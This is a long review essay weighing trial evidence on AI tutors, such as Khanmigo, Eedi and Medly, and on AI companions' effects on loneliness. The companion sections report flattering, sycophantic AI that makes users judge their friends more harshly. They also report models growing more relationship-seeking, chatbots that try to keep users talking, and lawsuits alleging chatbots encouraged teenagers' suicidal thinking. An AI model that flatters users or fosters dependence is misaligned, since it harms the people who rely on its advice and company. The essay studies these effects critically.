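The analysis of learning used 44 class-terms (a class-term is one class taught for one term). The researchers excluded ten others because students might have used AI in the exams. They had not registered this rule in advance because they hadn't foreseen the problem. The rule is sensible, but adding exclusions later always gives researchers some choice over which classes to count. The lecturers were volunteers who had designed the tools themselves, and they were probably keener than most.

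The researchers say they had too few classes to tell which tools worked, so the tutors or the client simulations might account for the whole gain. The 0.32 SD is therefore evidence that lecturers with good technical support can use AI to improve a course, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of an AI tutor alone.

### When the chatbot does the work

These positive results seem to conflict with one of the best-known experiments on AI in schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to the summary by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, access to the chatbot improved students' practice grades but lowered their scores by 17% on exams they took without it.

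The girl who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 shows how both can happen. If she asks a chatbot for the answer and copies down 5/6, her practice sheet is correct. But she still adds fractions the wrong way, and in the exam she will write 2/5 again. A classmate without the chatbot gets the practice question wrong, finds out why and has a better chance next time.

Bastani's team also tested a version called GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints that teachers had designed and withheld the solutions, so students had to finish the problems themselves. This greatly reduced the harm. Walker and colleagues credit this version with limiting the damage, but not with teaching students more than they would have learned without AI.

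An ordinary chatbot can sometimes help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. Those students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that result was less certain.

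Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students with ChatGPT were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduced the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

Contractor and Reyes attribute the conflicting findings to students using the same chatbot in two ways. Asking it to explain something makes each minute of reading more productive, while asking it to write the essay removes the reason to read. Whether a class gains or loses overall depends on how much its students do of each.

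Their chat logs fit this account. Among the students who used ChatGPT, 61% used it only to support their own work, and they were ahead of the control group on the test a week later. Another 9% used it only to do the work for them. This second group's essays were 1.5 SD better than the control group's while they had ChatGPT, but 0.14 SD worse when they wrote without it the following week. However, 9% of users is only about half a dozen people, and students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who had it do the work may have cared less about the subject from the start.

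The evidence that developers should make AI tutors withhold answers is weaker than it looks. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but unlike the ordinary chatbot it also had teachers' hints, and the experiment could not show which change mattered. Walker and colleagues describe a later experiment by Cao and colleagues, with 199 American college students, that had the opposite result. Students who got the correct answer and an explanation straight after trying a problem did better on the final test than students whose chatbot gave them encouragement and hints first.

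The two findings are compatible if the effect of seeing a solution depends on whether the student has already tried the problem. After an attempt, the solution serves as feedback, but a student who sees it first can skip the work. This explanation is plausible but not established. In another experiment in the Stanford review, 97 American graduate students practised writing hints for fixing faulty code. Requiring some of them to write their own hints before seeing the AI's made no significant difference to what they learned.

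### The evidence as a whole

Walker and colleagues' review, which Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on 10 November 2026, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and covers the 52 studies that can support conclusions about cause and effect. Of these, 42 involve tools for students. Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help students who used it to understand material than those who used it to produce work, but neither use had consistent effects.

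Some large and careful studies have had disappointing results. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform used by 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, and found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, so student satisfaction is poor evidence that a tutor works.

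Contractor and Reyes calculated an average effect, which the Stanford reviewers did not. Across 14 other experiments, it was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). For comparison, they cite an effect of 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring, from a 2024 paper by Nickow and colleagues. AI tools may therefore be about two thirds as effective as human tutoring, at a tiny fraction of the price. The comparison is rough because the 14 experiments tested very different tools, and many used short tests on material the students had just studied, which tends to produce larger effects.

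Researchers know almost nothing about how long the gains last. After a week, Contractor and Reyes's students kept about half of their lead in percentage points, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure that it had shrunk at all. One of the longer follow-ups in the Stanford review tested 85 Brazilian business students 45 days after they had prepared a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT scored lower, but they reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have remembered less because they studied less. The time saved is useful when the goal is to produce a presentation rather than to learn the subject.

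A trial lasting a few weeks also can't show what happens to a child who has had an AI tutor since the age of six. Such a child might cover far more material, or might never learn to persist with a problem alone. An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but there is no reason to assume that five years would produce thirty times as much, because the novelty would wear off and the gains on later topics might be smaller.

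Longer trials have their own problem, because the tutors change during the study. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind Gemini partway through the trial. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, propose running many short randomised trials and combining the results. Their four-week example trial tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science (GCSEs are the exams that pupils in England take at about 16). Pupils with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised in their own way for the same time.

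But 30.7% of the 929 pupils who took the first test never took the second, and the loss was greater in the group without Medly. If the missing pupils differed from those who stayed, the estimate could be too high or too low. Repeating the four-week trial with newer versions would keep the evidence up to date but leave the long-term effects unknown. Harrison and colleagues point out that a tutor's teaching methods change more slowly than the model behind it. Findings about when to give hints may therefore stay useful longer than findings about any particular product.

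## Why do many students gain little from an AI tutor they are given?

In most trials so far, somebody made sure that students talked to the tutor. A school that buys an AI tutor usually just makes it available and hopes students will ask it for help.

### Two years in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial of Khanmigo over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

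Khanmigo offered hints and questions but withheld answers. It was free for the students, the time was compulsory and a teacher was in the room, so most of the usual reasons for not using educational software did not apply.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) per school year. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practised more. The second-year gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

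Khan Academy does about as well without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In Tennessee, where students had Khanmigo, each hour of practice raised scores by roughly 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found a gain of 0.005 SD an hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. The comparison is indirect, because no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, but the gains there can be explained without the AI.

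Chat records suggest that many students gain little because they seldom ask the tutor for help. Oreopoulos and Low examined the messages of 563 students in the second year and found that only 4% had never used Khanmigo. But the median student sent it a message on about one practice day in three, and in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
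|---|---|
| A short answer to its question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Students' short answers are hard to interpret. Khanmigo asks a lot of questions, so a student who types "48" may be making no effort or may be answering its question as intended. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that many students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer and largely stopped using it when it refused.

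### Where the 0.14 comes from

Sal Khan prefers a larger estimate from the same trial, 0.14 SD, which is the implied effect of a full year of active participation (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*).

The smaller figure of 0.084 SD is an average over all the students in the chosen grades, including those who had left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat effect. Keeping the leavers in the average makes the comparison fair, since dropping them would remove many of the programme's successes. But it also dilutes the effect on students who stayed. On average, students in the chosen grades were in the sessions for 61% of the second year's terms. If the sessions helped only while students were attending them, the whole gain must have come from that 61%:

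0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD.

This assumes that students who left kept none of the benefit. Suppose 61 of 100 students are in the sessions and 39 have left. An average gain of 0.084 SD across all 100 adds up to 8.4, or 0.14 each if the 61 got all of it. If the 39 leavers had each kept a gain of 0.05, they would account for almost 2 of the 8.4, and the others would have gained only about 0.11 each. The 0.14 is therefore an upper limit if any benefit lasts. The division also widens the margin of error, which runs from almost nothing to about 0.27 SD.

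"Active participation" means being in the remedial sessions, so a student who practised all year without once opening the chat would count as a full participant. Nobody has estimated the effect of a year of regular conversation with Khanmigo. Dividing again by 17%, the share of sessions with a mistake that also had a message, wouldn't give that estimate, because it would attribute to the chat everything students learned from practising.

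### The five percent problem

Many students gained little from educational software long before chatbots. In 2024 Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem". *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains the rule of thumb that a program may work very well for students who use it as directed, but only about 5% of students do. If those 5% gain 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across the school is 0.015 standard deviations. A company that reports results only for those 5% can still truthfully advertise a gain of 0.3.

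Low use remains a problem with AI tutors. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Study* covers two randomised trials of a well-known AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school pupils. The pupils were supposed to use it for at least an hour a week, but they averaged just over two minutes a week in one school district and just over five in the other. Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that pupils never used the tutor nearly enough for the researchers to tell whether it worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

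Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, did better by one measure. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Teachers set the problems, and the tutor helped by text, voice or drawing on a virtual whiteboard. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. But two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such software.

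The 0.11 SD can't be attributed to Goblins, because nobody randomly assigned students to solve more problems. Of two students with the same September score, the keener one would probably solve more Goblins problems, and would probably do better in the summer test even without them. Teachers also decided whether to use Goblins with struggling students, with whole classes or not at all, so heavy and light users may have had different teachers.

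Randomised trials have this difficulty too when researchers compare heavy and light users within the group that got the tutor. In the Medly trial, Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, but they warn against concluding that answering more questions would raise marks.

How much students use a tutor depends a lot on their teachers. Eedi compared two earlier trials of its mathematics platform, which teachers used for homework. In the trial where the platform worked, teachers looked at the homework results and might start the next lesson with the question pupils had found hardest. In the other, which found a smaller and non-significant effect, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom. The trials may have differed in other ways, and Eedi has an interest in attributing the difference to teachers.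 But the explanation is plausible, because children have more reason to do homework that their teacher will discuss in the next lesson.

Schools can also take the tutor away. New York and Los Angeles have limited students' access to AI. In New Mexico, parents worried about how long Amira, an AI reading tutor, kept recordings of their children's voices. The Las Cruces school district switched off the recording and said it would stop using the program, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. Children may still find a tutor at home, but they lose the compulsory, supervised time that got the Tennessee students to practise.

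### The Maryland chatbot

An AI tutor could harm learning if it drew students away from other work. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose half the instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes in the autumn of 2025. Among classes in the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90 SD. Grades appeared to fall more for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

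Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced existing learning activities. A student who can ask a chatbot what the reading was about has less reason to do it.

Too few students used the assistant for this explanation to be plausible. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If using it caused the whole 0.37 SD fall in grades, users' grades must have fallen by an average of about 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1%. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD. These effects are implausibly large for a few sessions with a study aid.

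The harm might have come about in another way. For example, an official chatbot could have signalled that AI was welcome, and students might then have relied more on ChatGPT. The result could also be due to chance, because with only 15 instructors in each group, one group may have included more instructors who marked harshly or made little use of the online system.

The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its guided tutor mode switched on at the end of the term, so most of its users did not get a tutor in the usual sense either. Bartanen is right to doubt the headline result, but the usage figures are more convincing, and they fit the pattern in Tennessee.

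### A tutor that opens by itself

In both of Eedi's trials with Google DeepMind, the tutor opened after a wrong answer, so pupils did not have to ask for help. Eedi's *Launched* reports that the second trial began in April 2026 with 1,525 pupils in 10 UK secondary schools. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils.

The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of four kinds of help for the whole trial. Some got Eedi's standard videos and practice questions. The others chatted by text with a human tutor, an AI tutor, or an AI tutor that had a summary of the pupil's past mistakes and work habits. A human tutor approved the AI's messages.

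Tutoring helped in the short run. Pupils with any kind of tutor got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for those with the standard material. But after ten weeks, tutoring had not improved scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test. Pupils with AI tutors did about as well as those with no tutor, and pupils with human tutors did slightly worse, probably because they had covered less material in more depth.

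This suggests that low use is only part of the problem. Even pupils who pay attention to a tutor may not learn enough from it to raise their scores on a test of the whole subject.

The trial could easily have missed a small gain, though. Its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), gave a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, which were the largest. In the end, only 916 pupils took both Star Maths tests. The tutoring was also brief, since ten weekly sessions of about half an hour come to only about five hours. At the rate of learning in Tennessee, five hours of practice would add less than 0.04 SD, and the tutoring had to produce a detectable gain beyond that. The result rules out a transformation in one term, but it is little evidence for or against a modest gain that builds up over years.

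Girls with tutors did slightly better on Star Maths than girls without them, while boys with tutors did worse than boys without them, though this finding is tentative. The researchers suspect that a conversation after every mistake may feel like a sign of failure to some boys, and that typed chat favours confident readers and writers. Pupils use a tutor more when it interrupts them, but some may resent it.

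### Would a more capable AI get students to use it?

There is a reasonable case that it would. The Khanmigo that students ignored in Tennessee was a text chat, first released in 2023, that relied mostly on students to seek help. The girl who adds 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5 would have had to open the chat and put her confusion into words. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to frame the questions such a tutor needs.

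A better system could take over much of this work. It could speak, so that a weak reader or slow typist could join in. It could remember what had discouraged the student last week, and watch her work so that it could step in at the right moment. Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, thinks students liked the tutor partly because they could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes live experiments at Khan Academy and lists better models and personalisation among the changes that affected its measures of tutoring quality and engagement.

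Better judgement from the tutor would also help. One mother told LA School Report that her daughter stumbled over the word "usually" while reading to Amira. The tutor had her repeat the word and spent time on its definition, but the girl already knew what it meant and had only failed to sound it out. A child whose tutor keeps misjudging the problem has a good reason to stop using it. But a more intelligent tutor wouldn't help a child who won't try it, like the girl's brother, who looked at the screen and never gave Amira a chance.

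The evidence on individual features is mixed. Giving the AI extra information about each pupil did little to improve results in Eedi's second trial, perhaps because it already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer. The trial tested a fairly limited kind of memory, so it is weaker evidence about a tutor with detailed personal knowledge of a child.

A tutor's initiative seems to matter more, but only when it is hard for students to ignore. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students messaged it. On Eedi, a wrong answer led straight into a conversation with the tutor. Both tutors took some initiative, but they differed in how the lesson was organised. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to appear after a student gets a problem wrong.

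Scoring rules can also discourage students from working through problems with the tutor. One student in Tennessee demanded the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question already marked wrong. That is a sensible response to the scoring, and a more capable tutor would have met the same objection. Khan told Barshay that he plans to give students credit for reworking a problem with Khanmigo after a mistake, a change that requires no advance in AI.

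The opposing view is that motivation comes mainly from people and institutions. A recent brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, quoted by LA School Report, attributes the success of proven tutoring programmes to "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged". A teacher can set aside the time, notice that a child has stopped working and speak to the parents. An AI could perhaps notice too, but a school would have to give it the authority to set aside the time or speak to the parents. Khan himself now says the results have highlighted "how much motivation matters", Chalkbeat reports.

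Human encouragement does not guarantee learning gains either. Oreopoulos and Low report that assigning human tutors to encourage pupils to use the AI reading tutor raised use but not achievement. The extra minutes may have been too few, or the pupils may have put little effort into them.

Some students who ignore present AI tutors would probably use a more capable one, especially if typing or clumsy questions had put them off. But a more capable AI would also be better at doing their homework for them, and students would choose which way to use it. For reluctant schoolchildren, the evidence so far is stronger for protected time, teachers who follow up and a tutor built into the lesson than for a more intelligent tutor. Schools can arrange all three before AGI arrives, and would still need most of them afterwards.

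The best reason to doubt this conclusion is that no trial has tested an AI that children wanted to please. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that AI might work better the more closely it mirrors a human tutor. A human tutor helps partly by caring whether the student turns up, and some people already feel that a companion app would mind if they didn't.

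## What do AI companions do for the people who use them?

Many people who use AI for company feel that it cares about them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey of American users, 36% agreed that AI "cares about my well-being", and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. People talk to companions without prompting, whereas schools struggle to get pupils to use a free tutor. It is harder to tell whether the conversations do people good.

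### How many people use them

Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer users a character to befriend, confide in or romance. General assistants such as ChatGPT are mainly for other tasks, but far more people use them for company. The 2026 Elon University survey counted people as companion users if they had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. These ranged from romantic chat and advice on personal matters to simple amusement, which two thirds of the group reported. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI.

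British figures show the same preference for general assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a sample of 2,028 adults matched to the UK census for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. General assistants were more commonly used for companionship and emotional support than companion products, by 68% to 5%.

Surveys of teenagers vary even more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12%. The larger figure also includes teenagers who have used a companion only for fun, even if only once.

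| Group | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults online, 2026 | Any of Elon's seven purposes, in six months | 27% |
| US adults online, 2026 | Company when lonely | about 5% |
| US adults online, 2026 | Romantic chat | about 2% |
| UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, in a year | 33% |
| UK adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| US teenagers | Any use of an AI companion | about 75% |
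| US teenagers | Personal support from a chatbot | 12% |

Most young people with an AI companion also have friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes a report on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. A third said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7% all had an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of those who have one.

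### Fifteen minutes of company

The best-known evidence that companions help comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

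Only 54 people talked to the AI and 46 to a stranger, too few to show that the two were equally good. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the study, but the results held when they included those people. A chat with a stranger is also a weak comparison for a product that people describe as a friend.

In a second experiment, people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. A control group, who only answered the loneliness questions, also became less lonely over the week. The gap between the groups did not widen, so there was no sign that the relief from each conversation accumulated.

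De Freitas and colleagues also tested why the conversations help. They gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4 but with different instructions. One was a caring, friendly companion, one was an assistant that would discuss any topic without emotion, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness (points) | How far users felt heard (out of 100) |
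|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 71 |
| Unemotional assistant | 2.1 | 25 |
| Grammar and arithmetic only | −0.5 (a slight rise) | 12 |

The companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as the assistant, though both used the same underlying model. Users' feeling of being heard statistically explained more of the difference than their ratings of the chatbot's competence. That analysis is weaker than the comparison between chatbots, because the researchers didn't assign people to feel heard, and people whose mood had improved might have rated everything about the chatbot more favorably.

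Over a longer period, a person may help more than an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was not entirely even. The same review mentions a six-week study in which students with a companion designed for wellness had better well-being at the end than students without it.

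### A month of conversation

Longer trials have found less benefit. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a trial in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and in whether they were asked to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

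Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent socialising. Every group had a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both.

The comparisons between kinds of chatbot are more informative, but the differences were tiny. People who used a voice chatbot ended slightly less lonely than people who used text, after an adjustment for how long they had talked. That adjustment weakens the finding, because the kind of chatbot affected how long people talked. They talked to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. When the comparison is between people who talked for equal times, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike.

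Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial in which they varied how friendly the AI was. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version about either emotional subjects or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

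The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but this lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment grew, however, with people who had a warm version reporting more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and in 23% of participants wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern also found in addiction. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

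This attachment came with no measurable gain in mental health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a trivial average effect. People who discussed their feelings ended the month 0.06 SD worse off than people who discussed politics. Fang and colleagues also found that people assigned personal subjects ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own.

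Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without AI for the month, so the results only compare kinds of conversation with AI. Most participants were adults who hadn't gone looking for a companion. Very lonely people have more room to improve, and an average over 2,000 participants could hide a real benefit for a few dozen of them.

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people use companions?

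In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This widely quoted finding is only a correlation, like those between tutor use and test scores, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, with neither causing the other. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that wouldn't account for a later break-up.

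Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI and then 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as time with the AI replacing time with people.

The data fit that account, but they also fit the reverse, in which people who lose touch with friends turn to a chatbot. The second survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two thirds of the original users had also dropped out by then. The association is small. A person whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above average spent about 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of contact was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying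 the two gives a loss of about 0.02 SD in well-being through reduced contact.

The best evidence that AI use displaces human contact comes from an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and that group also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

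These people rarely used AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations collected. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Asking a relative for a recipe is an inefficient way to get one, but it also gives people a reason to talk to each other.

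The effect is small, and the design could have exaggerated it. Participants knew which group they were in, and anyone who believed that AI isolates people might have reported feeling better without it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

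The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why Zhao's finding seems to contradict De Freitas's. De Freitas and colleagues asked everyone in their 15-minute experiment to avoid other social activity, so the companion could not replace time with friends. In Zhao's experiment, people were free to spend time with each other instead. A companion can relieve loneliness for 15 minutes and still leave someone lonelier over a month if they spend some evenings with it when they would otherwise have gone out.

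### What people get, and what keeps them talking

An AI companion's clearest advantage over a friend is probably that it is always available. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by ill health, relied on AI for social needs. Another valued having a listener that never argued or showed off. Privacy matters too, since 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

Some people also use AI to prepare for dealing with other people. In the Elon survey, 17% had role-played situations they might face, and 53% agreed that they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with others. A shy person could rehearse asking for a pay rise a dozen times without embarrassment. This plausibly helps, but none of the trials above tested whether people who rehearsed with AI handled the real conversation better.

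Agreeing with users makes an AI companion pleasant, but it can also make it a poor adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Their three-week study included 1,364 American adults. One group discussed personal problems with an AI that flattered them, one with an AI that stayed neutral and one with an AI that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. Many of the set topics involved doubtful plans, such as dropping a friend or neglecting sleep.

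People who used the flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social life than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, but they did not spend less time with others. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A friend who is tired, or who thinks you behaved badly, may then seem worse company than before.

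In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose an AI's personality is therefore a weak protection against flattery.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep people talking, but a companion can also become hard to leave without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on users' ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appeals most in early conversations and less later, so these ratings overstate how much people will value warmth over time. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily. In the Elon survey, 35% of users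 said their AI sometimes agreed with them too much and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking, though only 6% said it ever discouraged them from talking to other people.

### Children and teenagers

The most serious allegations concern minors. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other families have alleged that companion apps had sexual conversations with children and encouraged self-harm.

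Companies responded with age limits and parental controls. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break.

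Age limits work only if a company can tell how old its users are, and a teenager shut out of a companion app can confide in a general assistant instead. Intervening when a user is in danger may drive away the people who most need help. One adult in the Elon survey valued AI as a place to express suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Such a person may need someone to act, but might stop mentioning those feelings if they expected that.

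The trials can't settle how dangerous companions are for children, because they recruited adults and because even a large trial would probably miss a rare disaster. Suppose a companion led to serious harm in one user in 100,000. A trial with 2,000 people would have about a 2% chance of including a case, while a product with ten million users would produce about 100. A trial could therefore find an average effect near zero for a product that is harmless to almost everyone but catastrophic for a few.

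### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts of companion use come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). In 2025, participants forecast what share of American adults would say they used AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from about 6% at the time (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

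The Elon survey gives a rough check on progress. It found that 36% of companion users, or about 10% of all adults online (0.27 × 0.36), used chatbots every day for some purpose. The share who use AI daily for company, which the survey did not measure, must be lower. The forecast for 2030 therefore requires substantial but not radical growth. Even if the share reached 30% in 2040, most adults would still not have a daily AI companion four years after the ten-year deadline.

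Experts are more pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships than about its effect overall. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Yet 57.5% of the same experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. More Americans think today's chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

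These judgements concern a distant outcome that nobody yet knows how to measure well. The trials support a milder worry, since the average harms they found were small and none lasted longer than a few weeks.

### What would AGI add?

More intelligence alone might add little to how much companions comfort people. De Freitas and colleagues ran their 15-minute experiment in 2023 with a version of GPT-3, and loneliness fell by 6.8 points. A year later, their companion built on the much more capable GPT-4 reduced it by 8.7 points in a single session and by an average of 5.9 in the week-long experiment. The participants and instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no large improvement. Changing GPT-4's instructions made a larger difference than switching from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

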